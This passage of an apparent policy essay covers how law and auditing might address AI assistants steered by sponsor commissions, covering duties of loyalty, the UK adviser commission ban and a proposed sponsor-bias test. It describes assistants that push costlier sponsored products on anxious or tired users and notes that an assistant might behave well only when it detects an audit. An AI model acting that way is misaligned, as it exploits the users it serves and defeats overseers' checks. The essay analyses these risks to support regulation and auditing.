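The general rules on misleading omissions would still apply, but an authority would have to show that the missing information was likely to change people's decisions. Under Article 26, the authority would only have to show that the assistant had not mentioned a payment its maker had received. This easier rule does not cover assistants that only advise, even though the experiment with sponsored books found that advice alone can have a strong influence. According to a survey that Busch cites, 46% of EU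 consumers already use AI tools to discover products.

### Proving that the steering changed a decision

When no specific rule applies, an authority usually has to show that the steering was likely to change what people did. Nobody can observe what one user would have bought from a neutral assistant, but an authority could compare the choices of people who use the assistant as it is with those of people who use a version that lists both policies neutrally.

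Suppose that 300 of 1,000 anxious users choose the €80 policy from the neutral list, and 500 of another 1,000 choose it when the assistant recommends it. If the recommendation puts nobody off, it changed about 200 decisions and cost those users €6,000 in total. That could be good evidence for a regulator, but it would be much less useful to a customer who sued, because any one of the 500 buyers has only a 40% chance of being among the 200. If the court required the customer to prove that the recommendation had probably caused the loss, it would reject the claim, and it could reject all 500 claims for the same reason.

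The authority also has to test the users whom the assistant steers. If one user in ten is anxious and rushed, and the assistant treats everyone else neutrally, a test on a representative sample would find that the share choosing the €80 policy rose only from 30% to 32%. To find the larger effect on the anxious, rushed users, the authority would need to know which users the assistant singles out. That information may exist only inside the model, and even its maker may not have it.

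### When the maker and the seller are different companies

In the insurance example, the maker gives the advice and the insurer sells the policy. EU and UK consumer law cover businesses that promote products as well as those that sell them, so an authority could act against the maker directly. The insurer could say that it only paid an ordinary commission and had no control over the conversation. An authority would have a better case against the insurer if it had paid more for anxious customers or had seen the conversations.

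The case is harder when another company developed the model. Suppose a travel site runs its assistant on another developer's language model, and that developer's training made the model tend to push expensive policies on anxious people. According to the CMA, the site is responsible for the assistant as if it were an employee. The customer can therefore complain to the site, but the site may be unable to see or change the effects of the developer's training. It can switch to another model or add instructions, though instructions did not reliably protect customers in Wu and colleagues' flight tests. Whether the site can recover its costs from the developer depends mainly on their contract.

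Busch finds little guidance in EU consumer law on how to divide losses between the user, the maker and the seller when an agent does something unexpected. Rules on defective products and unauthorized payments may settle some cases, but they fit a malfunction, such as an agent exceeding its spending limit, better than they fit the €80 policy, which does exactly what the insurer promised.

American courts have started to consider whom an agent acts for, though in a different kind of dispute. In August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. According to Legal 500, the court held, on the evidence before it, that under a federal computer misuse law the person directing the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems.

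This principle protects people who want to use an agent that a shop dislikes. If courts extended it to contracts, it could also hurt those people, because a purchase would count as the user's own act even if the assistant's maker had steered it for a commission. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would preserve the user's consumer rights in that case, but the user would still need to find out that the assistant had steered them and whom to claim the €30 from.

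## Should an assistant owe its user loyalty, and how would a breach be shown?

Under most of these laws, a user who overpays by €30 for travel insurance has a weak claim unless they can show that the assistant's advice changed their decision. A duty of loyalty could remove the need for that proof. Trustees and lawyers already owe this legal duty, which requires them to put another person's interests ahead of their own within a relationship. A strict duty of loyalty forbids the conflict of interest itself, whereas a ban on unfair practices applies when a practice harms people or is likely to.

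In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because she made the decision with a conflict of interest. By the same reasoning, the assistant's maker would breach its duty by taking €15 from the insurer on each sale, even if the €80 policy were the best one available.

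The difference matters most when an authority can show harm to a group but not to any one person. None of the 500 anxious users who bought the €80 policy could prove that the advice had changed their decision, but under a strict duty of loyalty all of them could complain about the commission. Courts traditionally make a disloyal trustee hand over the profit, whatever the loss to others, which here would be 500 × €15 = €7,500.

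The duty could also help American privacy cases get into court. The Supreme Court requires people who sue in federal court to show a concrete injury, which is often hard in privacy cases. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2022) argue that a breach of loyalty would be an injury in itself, since English and American courts have recognized such breaches for hundreds of years. But a court might not accept that an app is enough like a trustee for those precedents to apply.

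A legal duty of loyalty may still depend on harm to the user. The Data Care Act, a bill that Senator Brian Schatz introduced in 2019, would have forbidden online services to use identifying data for their own benefit and to a user's detriment, but only if the use would foreseeably cause "material physical or financial harm" or be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. A €30 loss might not meet either condition. A New York bill from the same year was much stricter and would have required companies to act in the consumer's best interests without regard to their own.

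### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act for a person who depends on them. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2015) describes doctors and lawyers as information fiduciaries. Their clients give them sensitive information, cannot easily judge their work, and have to trust them not to misuse what they learn. Balkin argues that many online services are in a similar position, because they encourage people to trust them but keep their operations secret.

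*Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (Balkin, 2018) sets out duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Companies would have to protect users' data and share it only with others who accept the same duties. They also could not profit at their users' expense or "act like con artists". Balkin's main example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting company. A personality quiz that 300,000 Facebook users took also gave its creator data on their friends, an estimated 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica used the data to target political ads. In Balkin's view, Facebook breached all three duties, including loyalty, because it let others manipulate its users for profit.

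This duty is milder than a trustee's. Balkin accepts that free services paid for by targeted ads create "a perpetual conflict of interest", but he does not consider such services a breach in themselves and opposes banning the ads. The duty is meant to limit the conflict and prevent manipulation. Someone would therefore still have to show that a company's advertising had become manipulation, which involves much of the difficulty that a strict duty avoids.

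### Duties to shareholders

The best-known criticism of Balkin's proposal comes from Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium: A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They point out that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. As long as only advertisers pay the company, it has little reason to put users first. They see no way to resolve the conflict in users' favor without dismantling the advertising business, which Balkin does not want to do.

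Richards and Hartzog reply that users should come first when duties to users and shareholders conflict. A partner in a law firm also owes duties to the other partners, but these sometimes give way to duties to clients. Many other laws reduce profits without making it impossible to run a company for its shareholders. Most of the companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts tell directors to pursue the stockholders' interests, but a federal duty of loyalty would override state law just as the federal minimum wage does.

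Tuch goes further in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), arguing there is no real conflict between a duty to users and directors' duty to shareholders. Delaware law already requires directors to run their companies lawfully, so if the law imposed a duty to users, directors would have to make sure the company honored it. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, both Delaware companies, often act as fiduciaries for their customers while their directors owe loyalty to shareholders.

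Tuch answers the legal objection but not the economic one. Directors may have to obey the law, but a company that earns money from disloyal advice still has a reason to interpret its duties narrowly. Tuch concedes that particularly strict duties could cut off some sources of income, and suggests this might be good.

Serwin, Richards and colleagues offer a different way around the dispute in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* (2026). They argue that Delaware directors already have a duty to oversee their company's use of personal data, because most businesses could no longer operate without such data. When Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking people across other apps, for example, Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. But directors owe this duty to the company, so while it may discourage risky uses of data, it would not give the user who overpaid for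 insurance a claim.

Khan and Pozen also doubt that Facebook resembles a doctor or lawyer, because it provides access to a network rather than expert judgment about each person, and it doesn't need to track people across the internet to do so. This objection is much weaker against an assistant. Someone who asks which insurance to buy wants individual advice, and the assistant can give better advice if it knows about the trip and the person's worries. Another of their objections still applies to assistants. Clients of traditional fiduciaries understand the basic terms of the relationship, but surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it classified their interests and traits.

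They worry more broadly that a duty of loyalty could take the place of stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies. Balkin, Richards, and Hartzog all also want competition reforms, but legislators may prefer to pass the law that disturbs the industry least.

### Loyalty for AI developers

Lange applies these duties to the companies that develop and run AI assistants. Such a company controls the assistant's training, memory and personality, and the user can neither inspect these nor check whose interests they serve. The company becomes a fiduciary by presenting the assistant as acting for the user and inviting the user to rely on it, even if its terms of service say otherwise. Its power over the user is not enough, since employers also have power over their employees. Lange thinks the company behind a general assistant is a fiduciary to someone who has used the assistant for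 months, given it custom instructions and trusted it with personal information.

A company can have such a conflict without any sponsors. Developers often train assistants on measures of how users respond, and according to Lange, whether this creates a conflict depends on the measure. Training on evidence that the assistant helped its users creates no conflict. User satisfaction is an imperfect guide to what is good for people, and relying on it becomes disloyal if the company knows about a problem but doesn't fix it because that would reduce use. Training an assistant to keep people using it or spending money creates a conflict from the start.

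Under Lange's account, a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralize the conflict by preventing it from affecting decisions about users. If that fails too, it must stop the activity. Neutralizing the conflict may be harder for an AI company than for a financial adviser. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, while an assistant trained to maximize sales may have learned to give biased advice without any reference to a commission.

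Lange's argument is less strict than the trustee example suggests. Lange writes that a conflict of interest is a breach even without harm, but also that loyalty allows commercial interests as long as they do not override the user's. A maker that takes a commission could therefore argue that it has neutralized the conflict, and a regulator would need a way to check that claim.

Under present law, a company that never looks for harmful patterns can be safer from liability than one that finds them. Lange's proposed duty of care would fill this gap. Lange argues that a company that could detect such a pattern and doesn't try has already breached its duty. However, the proposal sets standards for how companies should organize themselves, not a law that users could enforce, and no one has tested whether these standards would change how assistants behave.

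### When the UK banned advisers' commissions

British investment advisers used to have much the same conflict of interest as the assistant's maker, because the companies whose products they recommended could pay them a commission. At the end of 2012, Britain banned these commissions for advice on new investments, and advisers have since had to charge their clients directly. The ban did not cover most insurance or mortgages.

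The UK's ban on commissions for financial advisers seems to have reduced bias. In a 2014 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales had moved away from products that used to pay high commissions and toward those that had paid little or nothing.

But advice became harder to get for people with modest savings. The number of advisers fell around the time of the ban, especially at banks. The Financial Advice Market Review, which the regulator and the Treasury published in 2016, reported that the share of advisory firms that wanted clients with more than £100,000 to invest rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. The ban was only one of the causes, because the same reforms required advisers to have better qualifications, and banks were dealing with the costs of earlier mis-selling. Access later improved somewhat. In the regulator's surveys, the share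 of adults who had taken financial advice in the past year rose from 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020.

Some people gave up advice because they could see its price. Suppose a saver has £20,000 to invest and an adviser needs £600 to cover the work. Under the old system, a 3% commission would have paid for it, and the saver might hardly have noticed. If asked to pay the £600 directly, the saver may go without advice. That is a loss if the advice was worth more than £600, but biased advice may not have been worth that much.

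A ban on commissions might reduce access to AI assistants less than access to human advisers, because another conversation costs a company far less than an adviser's time. It would still leave other conflicts of interest. An adviser who charges a percentage of the money invested earns nothing by telling a client to pay off a mortgage first. A company that funds its assistant through subscriptions has no reason to favor an insurer, but it may still want users to depend on the assistant.

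### Who decides what is good for the user?

Loyalty can mean following a person's instructions or acting in their best interests. A lawyer generally has to follow a client's wishes, even unwise ones, while a trustee can refuse to buy a teenager a sports car and pay for their education instead. Richards and Hartzog prefer the best-interests version for online services, because few users understand the technology well enough to give useful instructions. For example, a service acting in a user's best interests might keep a deleted email for a short time in case the user deleted it by mistake.

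One objection to a duty of loyalty is that a company would be deciding what is good for adults. Richards and Hartzog admit that "every duty of loyalty has some measure of paternalism built into it". They try to contain it by limiting the duty to what people entrust to the service. A dating app would have to look after its users' interests in dating, but not make sure they brushed their teeth. This limit does little to reduce paternalism in a general assistant, which may help the same person with work, health, money and dating.

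Lange gives users more protection against unwanted help. In one example, a developer decides that people would be better off if their assistant challenged their requests more often, and announces an update. The update will reduce use, so the developer isn't acting for profit. Lange still considers it a breach of good faith if the change overrides how people have set up their assistants, even if the developer is right about what is good for them. The developer should consider offering the change as an option.

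Even an assistant that only obeys its user has to decide which of the user's wishes to follow. Liu and colleagues point out that a person's immediate desires can conflict with their long-term goals and earlier commitments. For example, someone who asked in January for help saving money may ask in June for the most expensive hotel in Rome. Reminding them of the plan and then booking the hotel seems reasonable, but neither version of loyalty specifies how hard the assistant should try to talk them out of it.

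Paternalism is a much weaker objection to the core of the duty. A rule against taking money from insurers still leaves users free to choose their own policy. It becomes paternalistic only if users cannot waive it. Richards and Hartzog would not allow waivers, because companies can too easily get people to click "I agree". But a ban on waivers would also apply to a well-informed person who would rather accept sponsored advice than pay for an assistant.

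### Free services paid for by advertising

Some people would lose a useful service if a duty of loyalty ended the advertising that pays for it. Suppose a free, sponsored assistant is worth $3 a month to someone, and its maker would have to charge $4 without sponsors. If the sponsored advice costs this person $2 a month through worse purchases, they are still $1 better off with the assistant than without it. If it costs them $5, they would be better off without it, but they may never find out because they can't see the better purchases they missed.

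Richards and Hartzog accept that the duty of loyalty they propose could end some business models. They would allow targeted ads that are openly presented as such and relevant in the user's interests, but not ads that are "relevant" only because the user is likely to give in. An ad for hiking boots could pass this test if it appears because someone asked about hiking boots, but not if it appears because the system predicts that the person is too tired to compare prices.

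A company under a duty of loyalty could therefore keep much of its advertising if it separated ads from advice and did not use what it knew about a person's weaknesses to choose the ads. Nobody knows how much revenue this would cost. The more a company earns from predicting users' weak moments, the more it would lose by stopping, and the more its users may be giving up for the free service without realizing it.

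### Measuring the harm

Some critics argue that a duty of loyalty would not work because violations would be hard to detect, according to The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* (2022). If the law forbids commissions, payment records are enough to show a breach. But if it allows a company to neutralize the conflict of interest instead, somebody has to measure whether sponsors still affect the advice. The following test illustrates how to do this, but it is not an established metric.

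Before the test, users state what they want, and the auditor uses their answers to score the value of every possible recommendation from 0 to 100. Call this value U. The auditor then makes the same requests to the assistant with and without a sponsor. The sponsor's cost to the user is

L = U(without sponsor) − U(with sponsor)

The auditor measures L once with a blank profile, so the assistant starts out knowing nothing about the user, and once with the full profile. The difference between the two losses, E, is the harm the user model adds. The table gives an invented example.

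| | Blank profile | Full profile |
|---|---|---|
| U without sponsor | 70 | 90 |
| U with sponsor | 66 | 79 |
| L, the loss due to the sponsor | 4 | 11 |

The sponsor lowers the user's score by 4 points when the assistant has no profile and by 11 when it has a full one, so E is 7 points. A user can be exploited and still be better off than if the assistant knew nothing about them. With a full profile and a sponsor, the user gets 79 points, compared with 70 from an unsponsored assistant with no profile.

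The maker would compare 79 with 70 and say that its profile helps people. A duty of loyalty requires comparing 79 with 90, because the user shared the information so that the assistant could use it on their behalf. As with the florist's bouquet, whether the user is worse off depends on the comparison, but here the duty determines which comparison to make.

An E of zero would not show that the assistant was loyal. If L were 4 points with either profile, the profile would add no harm, but the sponsor would still bias the advice. E can also be negative. In the flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, models generally recommended the expensive sponsored flight less often to users who seemed poor, so information about poverty could reduce the loss.

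E can be positive even when the assistant ignores the profile. Suppose the assistant always recommends the same sponsored product, worth 66 points to the user. Without a sponsor, it would find something worth 70 points with a blank profile and 90 with a full one. L is then 4 with the blank profile and 24 with the full one, so E is 20. The assistant has not used the profile to exploit the user, but denying the user the benefit of the profile may still be disloyal. To find out whether the assistant used the profile against the user, the auditor should also check whether the profile changed how often or how persuasively the assistant recommended the sponsored product.

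The test needs a fairly large sample. If users' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and a different group tries each of the four versions, an auditor needs about 260 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an E of 7. If the assistant exploits only one user in ten, the average E falls to 0.7, and the auditor needs about 100 times as many people. Running each user's request through all four versions would reduce the sample needed, because differences between users would largely cancel out.

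Li's simulation measured something close to L, because it fixed each shopper's preferences in advance and compared the results of misleading questions with those of neutral ones. The average loss was about 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an auditor of a real assistant could not fix people's preferences and would have to find out what they want.

### What the test misses

The score is reliable only if the preferences behind it are accurate. If the assistant collects them itself, slanted questions like those in Li's simulation can distort the score. Someone independent should therefore ask users about their preferences before they talk to the assistant. The test should also include the whole conversation, since an auditor who gives the assistant a complete list of preferences would never see which questions it asks.

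Users can also be wrong about what they want. Ben, who would pay $30 for a product worth $5 to him, might state preferences that give it a high score. Measuring his loss would require asking him again after he had used it. His new answer would reflect his mistake, but also luck and anything else that had changed since the purchase.

An assistant can also change its user's preferences. Suppose a user cares mainly about price in January but, after six months of sponsored conversations, mainly about brands. Judged by their June preferences, an expensive suitcase is a good recommendation and L is zero. Using their January preferences would make it a large loss, but would also count as a loss any purchase that reflects something they have genuinely learned. Comparing the user with similar people who used an unsponsored assistant for the same six months could show how much of the change was due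 to the sponsor, but not whether the new preferences were worse.

Some of the user model is also hard to remove. An assistant with a blank profile can still infer from the first few messages that someone is anxious and in a hurry. L with a blank profile may therefore already include some exploitation, which would make E too low. The sponsor's influence can be just as hard to remove. If a company rewarded its assistant for completed sales during training, deleting the sponsor's name from the instructions will not undo that training. The auditor would need a version trained without those rewards, which may not exist.

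Finally, an assistant may behave differently if it detects the test. A shopper with no history who lists preferences neatly and asks for one product doesn't much resemble a real customer. An assistant that treats such shoppers well and real ones badly would pass. Auditors can make this less likely by replaying real conversations, with permission, and changing only the sponsor or the profile. They can also compare test results with sales records. If the assistant rarely recommends the sponsored policy in tests but sells a lot of it to the public, the tests probably don't reflect how it treats real customers.

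### Keeping sponsors out of the recommendation

The most direct technical safeguard is to keep information about sponsors away from the software that makes recommendations. The parts of an assistant that ask questions, search for products and describe them would all need the same protection, because slanted questions can steer even a recommender that has no information about the sponsor.

Training can also defeat this separation. If a company uses its commission on each sale as the training reward, the assistant can learn which products earn the highest commissions without seeing a list of sponsors. Lange recommends separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design how the assistant treats users. It makes sense to separate the teams responsible for advertising revenue in the same way, but this will not achieve much if both sides report to a manager whose bonus depends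 on sales.

### Limits on memory

A company cannot exploit information it doesn't have, so Richards and Hartzog favor strict limits on what companies collect, how long they keep it and what they use it for. But in the example above, deleting profiles would lower the value of a loyal assistant's advice from 90 points to 70, and users of the sponsored assistant would also do worse, dropping from 79 points to 66.

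Limiting what the assistant may do with its memory would preserve more of the benefit. The assistant could use a person's budget to rule out expensive hotels, but not use signs of tiredness to time an offer. Richards and Hartzog point to the American health privacy rule as a model. It presumes that patients consent to uses of their data for treatment, payment and running the health system, and sets strict requirements for consent to other uses. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) calls for specific rules on personalization and influence to supplement the general duty of loyalty.

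Such limits are hard to enforce inside a language model, which may read everything in its memory at once. A developer could store stated preferences separately from inferences about mood or habits, and let the component that recommends products read only the preferences. That component could still draw new inferences during the conversation.

### Profiles that users can inspect and edit

Liu and colleagues want users to be able to see what an assistant has recorded about them, distinguish what they said from what it inferred, correct mistakes, and decide how long each entry lasts and which services can use it. A user who found the entry "accepts the first option when tired" could delete it. Liu and colleagues propose this as a research agenda and have not tested it. They also warn that a profile clear enough for the user to read could be more invasive, because it brings together information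 that separate companies used to hold.

The written profile may also be incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot's internal activations can contain information about a user that appears in no profile, and deleting an entry does not stop the model from inferring the same information again. Most people also don't have time to review hundreds of entries. Richards and Hartzog criticize privacy rules that leave this sort of work to consumers, and prefer protections that apply by default.

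Editable profiles may be more useful to auditors. An auditor could delete one entry, repeat the request and see whether the recommendation changed. If deleting the entry "accepts the first option when tired" lowered the price of the recommended suitcase from €80 to €50, that would be good evidence that the assistant had used it against the user.

### Access for auditors

These safeguards do little if the company alone decides whether they work. Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, proposes that American online companies should accept fiduciary duties and let regulators inspect their algorithms in return for their legal protection from liability for what users post. A company whose own assistant writes the text would have less reason to accept these terms, since it may not have this protection already.

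Lange would give independent reviewers access to a company's training data, its monitoring systems, and its estimates of what more monitoring would cost. The reviewers would have no commercial ties to the company and could publish what they found. The company would also keep records of why it made decisions that affect users. To measure L and E, reviewers would need to run the assistant with the sponsor and the profile removed, and to see who pays commissions and what the company rewards in training. An outsider with an ordinary account can do little of this.

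Giving auditors access to real conversations puts privacy at risk, because these contain some of the most private information people write down. Lange notes that monitoring users to protect them also gives the company more power over them. Auditors could do much of the work inside the company's systems and take away only the scores. Lange also warns that companies may adopt such measures to claim compliance while leaving the conflict in place. The scores would help expose this. If a company has separated its teams and hired reviewers but L is still 11 points, it has not neutralized the conflict, and under Lange's account it would have to stop taking the sponsor's money.
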